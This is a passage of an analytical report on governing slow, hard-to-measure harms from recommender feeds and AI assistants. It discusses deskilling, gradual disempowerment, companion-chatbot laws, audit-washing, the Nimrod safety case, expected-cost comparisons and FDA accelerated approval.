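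If deskilling is real, it could also make AI look better than it is. Budzyń and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of randomised trials in which AI raised detection by 8.1 percentage points. Suppose doctors in those trials also used AI on other days, and this had lowered their unaided rate from 28.4% to 22.4%. With AI they would reach 30.5%, only 2.1 points above their rate before AI was introduced. A trial of chat assistants could overstate their benefit in the same way if everyone in the comparison group already relied on one.

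For chat assistants, the equivalent test would track how well regular users perform with the assistant switched off, on tasks where losing skill would matter. Sharma and colleagues point out that losing the ability to navigate by the stars does little harm to someone with GPS. Losing the ability to notice when an assistant is wrong would be more serious, because people need that skill most when the assistant fails.

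### The gradual disempowerment argument

All these studies concern individuals. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue that AI could weaken people's influence over whole societies, even if no AI system ever tries to seize power. Douglas and another of the authors, David Duvenaud, later worked on the study of Claude. The argument has roughly four steps:

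1. AI becomes better or cheaper than people at more kinds of work, including making culture and running institutions.
2. Companies and governments that rely on it outcompete those that rely on people.
3. Institutions then need people less as workers, taxpayers and participants, so people have less leverage over them.
4. Institutions increasingly serve goals other than human ones, and people no longer have the influence to change this.

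Sharma and colleagues suggest an earlier stage, in which people working alone compete with teams of humans and AI. Someone might let an assistant write their work messages, even though the messages don't express what they value. If that team still does better than a person alone, important work could drift away from human values before AI replaces anyone.

This case rests almost entirely on reasoning about mechanisms. Studies of today's assistants can test small parts of it, such as whether people let an AI speak for them, but no outcome data can show how societies behave when they barely need human labour. Historical comparisons are loose. Governments funded by oil need less tax from their citizens, and some have been unresponsive to those citizens, but Norway stayed democratic after it found oil. The outcome may depend on how strong a country's institutions are before the money arrives.

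One objection is that people have influence for reasons other than being useful. Pensioners vote, and shareholders control companies they never work for. A defender can answer that people won and kept many of these rights while states and employers needed them. The main disagreement is probably about whether the rights would survive without that need.

Critics can also argue that AI systems that do what their users want would help people notice and resist the problem. But each company might still gain by replacing its own staff, even if everyone preferred that fewer companies did so. People would need to coordinate, and good personal assistants might help with that but wouldn't guarantee it.

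The argument also implies the direction of a change but not its speed, so almost any slow change could seem to confirm it unless its supporters name an observation that would count against it. For example, it would be evidence against the third step if AI caused the share of tax revenue that comes from wages to fall sharply in some countries, but their governments remained just as responsive to voters. Until somebody makes such a comparison, the argument is a good reason to monitor these links but not a reliable forecast.

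### Rules for companion chatbots in California and China

Lawmakers have started with a narrower problem, chatbots that act as friends or partners. California's Senate Bill 243, in force since January 2026, covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. China's rules on human-like AI services began as a draft that the Cyberspace Administration of China published in December 2025. The table shows the draft, which may differ from the final rules:

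| Requirement | Where | What it mainly judges |
|---|---|---|
| Tell users that they are talking to an AI if they might otherwise think it is a person | California | Design |
| Remind known minors to take a break at least every three hours | California | Design |
| Maintain and publish a procedure for handling suicidal thoughts | California | Procedure |
| Report the number of referrals to crisis services each year, from July 2027 | California | Procedure |
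| Do not aim to replace social contact or create dependence | China (draft) | Design rationale |
| Remind users to pause after two hours of continuous use | China (draft) | Design |
| Assess users' emotions and dependence, and step in when needed | China (draft) | Procedure, using early indicators |
| Carry out a security assessment on reaching 1 million registered users | China (draft) | Procedure |

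None of these requirements sets a limit on harm to users as a group. California's count of referrals comes closest to outcome data but, like a count of removed listings, it can rise just because detection improves. California's law addresses outcomes mainly through the courts, where someone injured by a violation can sue for damages.

The Chinese draft covers dependence more directly. Its ban on certain design goals would be hard to enforce without internal documents, because a company can create dependence without writing it down as a goal. Assessing each user's dependence could provide more useful evidence, but companies would have to monitor people's emotions, which is a serious intrusion on privacy.

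There is little evidence that the simplest safeguards work. In one of the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, telling people that a reply came from an AI did not significantly reduce the effect of flattery, though a label may still prevent other mistakes, such as believing that a chatbot has feelings. On a typical day of the four-week trial, no participant would have seen a reminder set to appear after three hours, and a teenager could talk to a companion for two hours every night without seeing one. An earlier version of California's bill went further by requiring operators to stop chatbots from using unpredictable rewards to encourage more use, but legislators removed that requirement before the bill passed.

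## How process assessment turns into paperwork, and what prevents it

California's law on companion chatbots requires companies to publish a procedure for handling suicidal thoughts. One company might write a careful procedure and train its staff to follow it, while another might have a lawyer write one in an afternoon and never show it to an engineer. A regulator who reads only the documents may not be able to tell the two companies apart.

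The second company is an example of *symbolic compliance*, in which an organisation adopts the visible forms that a law seems to require without changing much of what it does. The sociologist Lauren Edelman studied this among American employers after the civil rights laws of the 1960s. Those laws banned discrimination but were vague about what employers had to do, so many employers set up equal-opportunity offices and grievance procedures. Edelman argued that judges came to accept these structures as evidence of fair treatment, often without asking whether they worked. The same could happen under the Digital Services Act, which doesn't spell out what makes an assessment diligent. If regulators accept the format most platforms use, the platforms will have helped to set the standard for their own assessments.

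Audits can make this worse. In *The Audit Society* (1997), the accounting scholar Michael Power argued that auditors often check an organisation's systems of control because the work is hard to inspect, and that organisations respond by making themselves easy to audit. An auditor of the invented feed could confirm that a wellbeing committee met four times and kept minutes, without learning whether anyone changed the ranking.

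Before the Act's first audits, Meßmer and Degeling (2023) warned in *Auditing Recommender Systems* that a lack of concrete guidelines could encourage "audit-washing", in which platforms use audits to legitimise what they do and avoid responsibility. The first audit reports show that auditors sometimes checked only that a setting existed, which is one way audit-washing could happen, though the reports don't show that anyone intended to mislead.

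### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006 a British reconnaissance aircraft, Nimrod XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air. All 14 people on board died. The Nimrod already had a *safety case*, a structured argument that uses evidence to show that an aircraft is safe for a particular use. The safety case took nearly four years to produce and cost more than £400,000, according to the official inquiry, quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*.

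Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the inquiry, published his findings in *The Nimrod Review* (2009). He concluded that fuel had most likely overflowed during refuelling and reached a hot-air duct in the lower fuselage. A British manual on safety cases for military aircraft, *MASSC Issue 3*, lists several errors in the Nimrod's:

| What the authors wrote | What was true |
|---|---|
| A system to detect and suppress fires protected the compartment | The compartment had neither |
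| The hot-air duct was in use only while the engines started | Crews routinely used it throughout the flight, for extra air conditioning |
| Insulation kept the surface of the hot pipes cooler | The insulation had gaps, was in poor condition in places and did not cover some parts |
| A fuel coupling would leak once in a million flying hours | Couplings leaked about 30 times a year in 1988, and about once a fortnight by 2006 |

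Anyone who flew or repaired Nimrods could have corrected most of these statements. But the crews and engineers at RAF Kinloss, the Nimrods' home base, had no part in writing the safety case, and very few knew it existed, according to *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017).

The assessment did not include the most likely route to the fire. A valve ahead of the compartment could release fuel during refuelling, and the fuel could run back along the outside of the fuselage and seep in through the joints. Earlier flights had shown that this could happen.

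They did list the danger from the hot duct, as hazard H73, but never assessed it properly. According to the review's executive summary, reprinted online as *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, the manufacturer, BAE Systems, left H73 "Open" and "Unclassified", and deliberately did not tell the Ministry of Defence how many other hazards it had left that way. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, signed off BAE's work without reading any of its reports. The ministry's team later rated H73 "Tolerable".

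Haddon-Cave traced much of this to a belief that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. People who already believe a system is safe tend to see a gap in the evidence as unfinished paperwork rather than a possible danger.

A good safety record is also weaker evidence than it seems. If a fleet flies 300,000 hours without a fatal fire, we can rule out with 95% confidence only rates above about one fire in 100,000 hours (3 divided by the hours flown), and only if the aircraft and their use stay the same. The Nimrod aircraft and their use both changed. BAE's predecessor added permanent refuelling equipment in about 1989, the RAF flew the aircraft more heavily from the late 1990s, and the aircraft were getting old. A platform could make the same mistake by treating years without an obvious disaster as strong evidence that its feed is safe.

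Haddon-Cave concluded that a competent safety case would have prevented the accident. He had the benefit of hindsight, but his judgement seems fair because the leak records already existed and a hot-air duct had burst on another Nimrod in November 2004. We can't tell from one accident how often safety cases fail, but Haddon-Cave also listed a dozen shortcomings in military safety cases generally. Lord Cullen's inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash had reported several of them in 2001, the year BAE began work on the Nimrod safety case.

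### Five warning signs

A platform's risk assessment can go wrong in similar ways. A reviewer can look for these signs:

| How the assessment fails | Sign for the reviewer | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Generic evidence | The text would be just as true of a competitor | Temu relied on general information about online shopping |
| Conclusion written first | Ratings improve without new evidence, and no finding changes the design | H73 went from "Unclassified" to "Tolerable" |
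| Safeguards counted because they exist | The company lists them without figures on use or effect | Break reminders that 99% of teenagers never turn on |
| Auditor depends on the company for payment | The auditor repeats the company's statements and describes no tests of its own | An auditor accepts that a screen-time tool works because the company's policy describes it |
| Design rationale composed for the regulator | The earliest version is dated after the launch, and the engineers don't recognise it | The invented company writes about "user choice", but its launch messages mention only watch time |

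The last two examples are invented. QinetiQ's failure on the Nimrod shows that a formally independent adviser can still not do the work.

None of these signs is proof. A small company may use a template because it has no specialist staff, and engineers may write down their real reasons late because they were busy. Several signs together are more worrying than one.

Simple arithmetic can help with the second sign. Suppose a company assesses 30 risks, and an honest assessment of each has a 10% chance of leading to a product change. If the risks are independent, the chance that none leads to a change is 0.9³⁰, or about 4%. A company that reports 30 assessments and no changes may have an unusually safe product, but the reviewer should ask to see the risks that came closest to requiring a change.

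The date of an assessment is probably the most useful single clue to whether it is just paperwork. Tim Kelly, a safety engineer whom Haddon-Cave cites, described the "apologetic safety case", which engineers write after the design is final. If they find a serious fault at that stage, they can do an expensive redesign, limit how people use the product, or argue that the fault doesn't matter, which is by far the cheapest option.

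The length of a safety case is a poor sign of care. Haddon-Cave found that safety cases were often made long to justify invoices and give the reports a "thud factor". Padding also hides the main dangers among trivial ones, so a reviewer could ask the company to describe its three worst risks on one page.

### What experiments on accountability found

Psychologists have tested whether people judge better when they must explain how they reached a decision (*process accountability*) or when only the result counts (*outcome accountability*). In a 1996 study, Karen Siegel-Jacobs and Frank Yates asked people to judge other people's attitudes. Some expected to justify their method, and others to answer only for their accuracy. Accountability for the method led to better judgements. Siegel-Jacobs and Yates compared outcome accountability to shouting "get a hit" at a baseball player, which adds pressure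 but no guidance.

Later results were more mixed. *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance* (De Langhe, van Osselaer and Wierenga, 2011) reports three studies in which people combined several clues into one judgement. Process accountability had an advantage in relatively simple tasks, but not in complex ones where the meaning of one clue depended on another. *Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy nor strategy use* (2017) reports no benefit to accuracy.

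Judging a feed looks more like the complex task. Two hours of video after midnight may be harmless for a student on holiday and harmful for one with school in the morning, so an assessor can't judge the feed by minutes alone.

Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017) ran a much longer test, reported in *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*. They randomly assigned more than a thousand forecasters to be held accountable for their reasoning, their accuracy, both or neither. Over ten months, the forecasters could answer up to 137 questions about world events, such as whether the World Health Organization would report Ebola in an EU country.

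Forecasters who were accountable for their accuracy or their reasoning did better than those accountable for neither. Accountability for accuracy improved forecasts more, and the gap grew over time. But forecasters who had to explain their reasoning shared knowledge more effectively, which helped others make better forecasts. Those accountable for both were more accurate than those accountable only for reasoning, and they shared knowledge better than those accountable only for accuracy.

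Chang and colleagues suggest that standard practices help people avoid common errors at first, but can later discourage them from trying something better. Their forecasters could learn from mistakes because many questions had answers within months. Staff at the company behind the invented feed won't learn that quickly how the ranking affects wellbeing. They could still be accountable for early predictions, such as how many users will turn on a reminder, and explain their reasoning about the later effects.

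All these experiments tested people with little reason to prefer a wrong answer. A company may profit from a low risk rating, and better reasoning by its staff won't remove that incentive. Laboratory results also may not carry over to workplaces. *A Field Experiment Testing Whether Accountability Reduces Racial Gaps in Performance Evaluations* (2026), in which 3,266 managers rated 17,149 employees, found no evidence that making managers accountable closed the gaps between ratings of white and minority staff.

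### Remedies and the evidence for them

Meßmer and Degeling propose breaking each broad risk into scenarios that a test could contradict. A scenario describes who is affected, the harm, the part of the platform involved and the wider consequence. For the invented feed, one scenario might be that teenagers who watch in the evening go to bed later because the ranking rewards minutes watched late at night. Before its trial, the company could predict that the average delay will be under five minutes and agree to postpone the launch if it is longer.

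A prediction like this requires evidence about the company's own feed, and it can turn out to be wrong. The company might choose only scenarios it expects to pass, so outsiders should choose some of them. Meßmer and Degeling want researchers and representatives of the people affected to take part in the process. Their audit proposal is sensible, but it does not test whether such audits reduce harm.

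Haddon-Cave recommended renaming safety cases "Risk Cases", so that authors would look for dangers instead of arguing that a system is safe. He also wanted them to be short and written with help from the people who operate and maintain the equipment. For a feed, those people would include the engineers who run its experiments and the staff who answer complaints. But people who built a system may be reluctant to criticise it, so someone else should try to prove them wrong. The military manual allows various kinds of independent reviewers, provided that commercial interests, colleagues or rank do not unduly influence them.

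Good evidence supports changing how auditors are paid. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year field experiment on pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there normally chose and paid their own auditors, who often reported emissions just under the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a central fund and had others repeat some of their measurements. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories reduced their pollution.

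The experiment changed several things at once, so it is hard to know which mattered most. It is also much easier to remeasure a chimney's emissions than to recheck a judgement about "foreseeable" harm to wellbeing. The experiment is still a strong reason to question the Digital Services Act's rule that platforms select and pay their auditors.

Publishing assessments lets outsiders look for contradictions, as KGI did when it compared platforms' assessments with American court documents. It may also make staff less candid, so a platform could publish its predictions and test results but give its internal discussions only to the regulator.

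Fines give companies a reason to take assessments seriously, but it is too early to know whether the fines for Temu and AliExpress have made either marketplace safer. If recording a risk leads to a larger fine than never looking for it, a company's lawyers will probably advise staff to write less down. Regulators should therefore fine companies most heavily for ignoring data or claiming untested benefits, and treat a company more lightly if it reports a bad result and acts on it.

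Spot checks of outcomes can catch false claims. Suppose a platform lists 40 safeguards and 10 of them don't work. A regulator who tests five at random has a 78% chance of finding at least one of the failures. The platform shouldn't know in advance which five will be tested, or it could repair only those. The Commission's test purchases from Temu are an example of this approach.

### Outcome targets can be gamed too

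Companies can easily fake documents, but they can also game targets for results if regulators set those instead. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that software in its diesel cars could detect an official emissions test and reduce pollution while the test ran. The fraud came to light partly because researchers had measured the cars' emissions on the road. A platform might similarly optimise whatever indicator its regulator measures, and that indicator can then stop predicting the harm.

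Blaming people for bad outcomes can also produce more paperwork. In *Intelligent Management of Intelligence Agencies*, Tetlock and Mellers (2011) observe that critics blame intelligence agencies both for missed threats and for false alarms, even though some events may be impossible to predict. They argue that this encourages "bureaucratic symbolism over substantive reform", and want politicians of different parties to agree on transparent measures of performance. A platform that had to pay whenever its users' wellbeing fell, whatever the cause, might likewise spend its money on proving it had been careful.

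*Process Versus Outcome Accountability* points out that most accountability systems mix process and outcomes. Checking one can help catch cheating on the other. For example, if a company met a target for night use by moving the same viewing to 5 a.m., its notification schedule would reveal this.

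## Deciding before the evidence is complete

Someone who suspects that a feature causes gradual harm can restrict it now, leave it running until outcome data arrives, or allow it on conditions, such as a one-year limit with a test at the end. Putting off the decision has the same effect as choosing to wait, because the feature keeps running.

### Comparing the costs

Suppose a feature is worth 10 arbitrary units a year to its users for five years. There is a 50% chance that it is harmful, in which case it also does 20 units of irreversible harm a year. Given the time needed to detect, attribute and act on the harm, outcome data will arrive only after the five years are over. The total loss from each choice is the value that users lose plus the expected harm.

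Restricting the feature now results in a loss of 10 × 5 = 50, whether or not the feature is harmful. Waiting results in a loss of 0.5 × 20 × 5 = 50.

The third choice is to allow the feature for a year, then switch it off if an early indicator points to harm. The indicator is right 80% of the time, both for harmful features and for harmless ones:

| Part of the cost | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
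| Harm in the first year | 0.5 × 20 | 10 |
| Value lost when the indicator points to harm | (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) × 10 × 4 | 20 |
| Harm that the indicator misses | 0.5 × 0.2 × 20 × 4 | 8 |
| **Total** | | **38** |

The second row includes the value users lose when the indicator is right, because they enjoy harmful features too. Even a perfect indicator would leave a loss of 30.

If p is the probability that the feature is harmful and a is the indicator's accuracy, the cost of the third choice simplifies to:

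cost = 60p + 40(1 − a)

With an 80% accurate indicator, the best choice depends on p:

| Probability of harm | Restrict now | Wait | Allow for a year, then act | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 50 | 10 | 14 | Wait |
| 0.3 | 50 | 30 | 26 | Allow, then act |
| 0.5 | 50 | 50 | 38 | Allow, then act |
| 0.7 | 50 | 70 | 50 | Tie |
| 0.9 | 50 | 90 | 62 | Restrict |

If the initial probability of harm is 10%, a bad test result isn't worth acting on. It would raise the probability to only about 31%, so the expected harm would be about 6 a year, which is less than the feature's benefit of 10. If the initial probability is above 70%, the expected harm in the first year is too great to justify the test.

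The indicator's accuracy matters just as much. If the probability of harm is 0.5, each additional 10 percentage points of accuracy lowers the expected loss by 4 units, and with an indicator that is right half the time, the loss is back to 50. At 60% accuracy, the third choice is best only if the probability of harm is between 0.4 and about 0.57. The 80% accuracy figure is an assumption, and nobody has shown that any early indicator predicts a feed's effect on wellbeing that well.

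The advantage of the third choice also depends on the harm building up gradually. If the same 100 units of harm all occur at once in the first year, a one-year trial has an expected harm of 50 units before anyone reads the indicator. Switching the feature off at that point prevents none of it, so the trial is no better than waiting.

### The value of keeping options open

Economists call part of the third choice's gain "quasi-option value", which the OECD defines as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. Arrow and Fisher used the term in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974). They studied decisions such as whether to develop a wilderness, where the developer cannot undo the project but may learn more by waiting.

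*Quasi-Option Value* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1985) explains it with a two-period model. In a version with invented numbers, a company can launch a feature that it could never withdraw. The feature gains 10 in the first period, then either gains 40 or loses 30 in the second, with equal probability.

| Choice | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Launch now | 10 + 0.5 × 40 − 0.5 × 30 | 15 |
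| Wait, learn nothing, then launch | 0.5 × 40 − 0.5 × 30 | 5 |
| Wait, learn the truth, then launch only if it is good | 0.5 × 40 | 20 |

The quasi-option value is the difference between the last two rows, 15. A company that forgets it can learn by waiting will value launching at 15 and waiting at 5, so it will launch now, although waiting is worth 20. But irreversibility doesn't always justify waiting. If the feature gained more than 15 in the first period, launching now would be better.

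This argument assumes that people can get the information without a launch. Fisher and Hanemann agree with critics that the case for starting at least part of a project is stronger if people can learn only by going ahead. Their example is drilling exploratory wells to find out whether there is oil under the sea. But they think research can usually answer questions about environmental damage without any development.

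Feeds fall somewhere in between. A company can study the mechanism and old data before launch, but it can't learn how a new ranking affects people over a year unless some people use it. Fisher and Hanemann next ask how much development it takes to get the information, and for feeds that is the practical question.

For a feed, a pilot with 1% of users may be enough. In the example where all 100 units of harm come at once, the company could first try the feature on 1% of its users for a year. The expected harm in the pilot would be 0.5, and the other 99% of users would lose 9.9 of value while they wait. After the pilot, the company would lose 20 of value when the indicator points to harm, and the indicator would miss 9.9 of expected harm. The total is 40.3, compared with 50 for restricting or waiting. But a pilot, like a holdout, can't measure an effect on a whole society.

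A restriction can be hard to reverse too. The OECD points out that the costs of a policy may be irreversible, for example when firms buy equipment that has only one use. If a ban leads a company to scrap a system and dismiss the engineers who understand it, lifting the ban a year later won't bring the system back. A regulator that wants to be able to change its decision later should prefer a pause to a permanent ban while the evidence is weak.

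### The precautionary principle and Sunstein's objection

The precautionary principle has several versions. In the 1992 Rio Declaration, governments agreed that where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is not a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. The declaration leaves open which measures to take. The Wingspread Statement, which a group of scientists and campaigners issued in 1998, goes further. It calls for precautionary measures whenever an activity threatens health or the environment, and for the people who want to carry out the activity to bear the burden of proof.

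The legal scholar Cass Sunstein criticised the stronger version of the precautionary principle in *Laws of Fear* (2005). He argued that restrictions carry risks too, so a principle that forbids taking risks would forbid both the activity and the restriction. For example, a ban on a feed might protect some teenagers' sleep but cut others off from the only people they can talk to about an illness. He thinks people overlook the risks of restrictions because they notice some dangers and ignore others.

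Sunstein is right that restricting is not automatically the safe choice. In the example, restricting guarantees a loss of 50. But his objection has less force against the moderate versions of the precautionary principle that governments mostly use. The European Commission's 2000 statement on the principle asks for measures that are proportionate, account for the costs of both action and inaction, and are open to review as new data arrives. Sunstein himself accepts precautions against catastrophes and some irreversible harms. Defenders can also cite Hansen and Tickner, who found that few of the cases critics had called false alarms really were.

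A cautious decision-maker can count irreversible harm double. With a 0.3 chance of harm, the expected loss is then 60 from waiting and 50 from restricting, so restricting is better than waiting. But allowing the feature for a year and then acting has an expected loss of only 36.8, so in this example greater caution is a reason to test early rather than to ban.

Two people could agree on every number in the calculation and still disagree about whether the tradeoff is fair. The benefit may go to millions of people who enjoy the feed slightly more, while the harm falls on a few thousand teenagers.

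### Who bears the burden of proof

When the evidence stays unclear, the outcome depends on who has the burden of proof. At a probability of 0.5, restricting and waiting have the same expected loss, so if those are the only choices, the burden of proof determines which one is chosen. Drug companies generally have to show that a drug is safe and effective before they sell it, but platforms can launch a feature without permission. Under the Digital Services Act, platforms have to assess a feature's risks, but the Commission has to show that they broke the law.

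There are good reasons to put more of the burden of proof on platforms. A platform holds the data, can run experiments that outsiders can't, and earns money while the question stays open. If regulators have to prove harm before they act, a company benefits from never measuring it.

The main objection is that nobody can prove a feature harmless. Suppose a company surveys 40,000 people with the feature and 40,000 without it, and finds no difference in wellbeing. The 95% confidence interval would still include a loss of up to 0.014 standard deviations. A rule requiring proof of no harm would ban every feature, and meeting even a reasonable standard could be too expensive for small companies.

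A more workable rule would require a large platform to rule out harm above a stated size by a stated date. The invented company could meet that requirement, and a regulator could check whether it had.

People who put the burden of proof on regulators sometimes also set the standard of proof too high. In the example, restricting is better than waiting if the expected harm exceeds the benefit, which means the probability of harm must be above 10 / 20, or 50%. Someone who insists on being 95% sure before restricting is acting as if the harm, if it exists, were only about 5% larger than the benefit. If the harm were 100 a year, a probability just above 10% would be enough to justify restricting.

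### Accelerated approval of drugs

American drug regulators have used a version of the third choice since 1992, when the AIDS crisis had made long trials hard to defend. Under accelerated approval, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve a drug for a serious disease based on an early indicator, such as tumour shrinkage. The U.S. Code's *Expedited approval of drugs for serious or life-threatening diseases or conditions* requires the indicator to be "reasonably likely to predict clinical benefit". The FDA can then require the company to run a confirmatory trial to test whether the drug helps people live longer or feel better.

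In *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs*, Naci, Shahzad and colleagues (2025) estimated that early access gave older Americans on Medicare, the public insurance programme, about 76,000 extra years of life between 2012 and 2022. Three of the 90 approvals they studied accounted for 68% of the gain. Fewer than half of the patients received a drug for a use in which it was shown to extend survival, and 17% received one for a use that later lost its approval. The gain is an estimate from a model, but the pattern suggests that the large benefits of a few approvals outweigh the disappointing results of many others.

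Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff (2024), in *Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval*, checked what happened to 46 approvals from 2013 to 2017, each for one drug and one use. After more than five years:

| Did confirmatory trials show longer survival or better quality of life? | Approvals |
|---|---|
| Yes | 20 (43%) |
| No | 19 (41%) |
| No results yet | 7 (15%) |

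The FDA had nevertheless converted 29 of the 46 to regular approval, so at least nine got it without showing either benefit. In a larger group of 48 conversions, only 19 were based on longer survival. Another 21 were based on how long patients lived without their cancer getting worse and seven on tumour response, so in many cases the FDA confirmed one early indicator with another. The remaining conversion came despite a negative trial.

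These figures don't mean that 19 of the drugs were useless. AACR's *Fewer Than Half of Accelerated Approval Drugs Showed Clinical Benefit* (2024) notes that larger or longer studies might give different results. It also quotes Cliff's warning that the FDA gives up "significant leverage" when it converts an approval, because it is then harder to get further trials finished or to withdraw the drug.

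Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff found that the time from drug approval to withdrawal fell from 9.9 years to 3.6 over the period they studied. *Strengthening the FDA's Accelerated Approval Pathway* (Kaltenboeck, Ollendorf and Emond, 2026) cites a 2022 government report in which 104 drugs had unfinished confirmatory trials, and the trials for 35 of them were behind schedule. When the FDA proposed withdrawing Makena, a drug to prevent premature birth, the manufacturer contested the proposal and the process took 30 months.

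Congress reformed the FDA's accelerated approval system in late 2022. The FDA must set the conditions for any required trial by the day it approves the drug, and these can include enrolment targets and a completion date. It can also require the trial to be under way before approval. Companies report their progress about every 180 days. The FDA can withdraw approval through a faster procedure if the company doesn't run the trial diligently, if the trial fails to confirm the benefit, if other evidence shows that the drug is not shown to be safe or effective, or if the company promotes the drug misleadingly. The company still gets an explanation, a meeting and a written appeal, and the public can comment.

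Starting the trial early makes sense because patients are less willing to join once they can get the drug outside it. *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* found that confirmatory trials which began before approval finished sooner, though this may be because companies start early on the drugs they expect to succeed. A platform that launches a feature to everyone has a similar problem because it has no comparison group left.

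The new withdrawal powers seem to help. The FDA withdrew Pepaxto, a cancer drug, seven months after proposing to do so, even though its maker contested the decision. That is only one case, and a fast withdrawal doesn't make up for a slow trial. *FDA Withdraws Zepzelca Approval for Previously Treated Small Cell Lung Cancer* (Attobrah, 2026) describes a recent example. The FDA approved Zepzelca in June 2020 because it shrank tumours. In the confirmatory trial, patients on the drug alone lived for a median of 8.7 months, compared with 10.7 on older chemotherapy. The company announced the result in June 2026, six years after the approval, and the FDA withdrew the approval for that use on 30 September, less than four months later.

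The FDA has similar trouble with studies it orders outside this system. When it approved Tavneos, a drug for rare autoimmune diseases, in 2021, it required a safety study of 300 patients. By autumn 2025, the company had enrolled 21 (Hilzenrath, 2026, *The Drugs and Devices Have Been on the Market for Years*). Meanwhile, the FDA had identified dozens of cases of liver damage that the drug possibly or probably caused.

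The FDA has also sometimes been flexible about what counts as success. The US health department's inspector general reviewed 24 accelerated approvals in *How FDA Used Its Accelerated Approval Pathway Raised Concerns* and had concerns about three. For two of those three, the FDA had considered analyses that were not in the company's original plan. Two of the three drugs are now off the market.

Accelerated approval is only partly comparable to feeds because it is for people with serious diseases and few alternatives, who may die before a long trial ends. Waiting for a new video ranking doesn't put anyone at that risk, so the case for launching early is weaker. But a platform can easily get a comparison group of hundreds of thousands of people, which no cancer trial can.

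### A combined procedure

A platform could put these lessons together in six parts:

| Part | What it involves | Who runs it | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanism review before launch | Trace the path from design to harm, and list other effects, including good ones | The engineers who built the feature, with specialists in the suspected harm | A reviewer whom the regulator assigns and a common fund pays |
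| Written predictions | State the expected effect on each link, with a number and a date | The company's research team; outside researchers add some of their own | The regulator keeps a dated copy |
| Early indicators | Measure the first links within weeks, plus one indicator that staff have no target for | The research team, not the team that gains from the launch | An independent auditor reruns the analysis and tests the feature from outside |
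| Holdout | Keep a random 1% of users on the old version | The company's experiment team | The auditor checks that nobody neglects the old version |
| Thresholds for action | Agree which results will lead to which changes | A named executive with the power to switch the feature off | The regulator agrees the thresholds before launch and sees the results |
| Expiry date | Switch the feature off on a set date unless someone renews it | The company's board | The regulator, or an independent panel, approves or refuses renewal |

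The first part should come early enough to change the design. If the review finds a harm that would come all at once, the company should start with a small pilot or not launch at all. If it finds only weak paths to harm and the feature is easy to withdraw, the company can skip the rest. The full procedure is worth doing only for big changes, such as a new ranking objective, a new default or a launch to children.

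The company behind the hypothetical feed predicts that bedtimes will slip by less than five minutes on average. It could commit in advance to stop rewarding minutes watched after midnight if the average delay is five minutes or more after eight weeks. It wouldn't have to prove that anyone's wellbeing had fallen, because users would lose little from the change if the worry turned out to be wrong.

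The thresholds for wellbeing need more care, because they have to say what happens when the result is unclear. Suppose 45,000 people in each group answer a survey after a year. The company and the regulator could agree on these rules in advance:

| Wellbeing on the new ranking compared with the old one | Action |
|---|---|
| The whole 95% confidence interval is below zero | Withdraw the new ranking |
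| The interval rules out a loss of 0.02 standard deviations or more | Renew for two years and keep the holdout |
| Neither | Continue for six months without expanding, survey more people, then apply the rules again |

If the ranking really lowers wellbeing by 0.02 in the first year, these rules would withdraw it about 85% of the time and wrongly renew it about 2.5% of the time. If it has no effect, they would renew it about 85% of the time. The two-year limit on renewal matters because a harm too small to find after one year may be clear after three.

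The expiry date shifts the burden of proof to the company after the first year. Until then, the company can run the feature unless somebody finds a problem. Afterwards, the feature shuts off unless the company can rule out a harm of the agreed size, so delaying the study no longer benefits the company. The holdout also keeps the old ranking in working order, so the threat of switching back is realistic.

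Kaltenboeck and colleagues report two worries about expiry dates for drug approvals. Automatic expiry takes away the regulator's discretion when results are ambiguous, and the FDA may not have enough staff to review every approval again. Letting the regulator grant one short extension would solve most of the problem with discretion. Limiting the procedure to major features on the largest platforms would reduce the staffing problem.

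The Digital Services Act doesn't give the Commission a general power to approve features before launch, so a platform would have to adopt much of this procedure voluntarily or as part of binding commitments. The Commission could still ask for the written predictions and the holdout results when it judges whether a risk assessment was diligent. A company that adopts the procedure voluntarily should at least let people whose pay doesn't depend on the feature decide on renewal, and publish the expiry date so that outsiders will notice if it passes without a decision.
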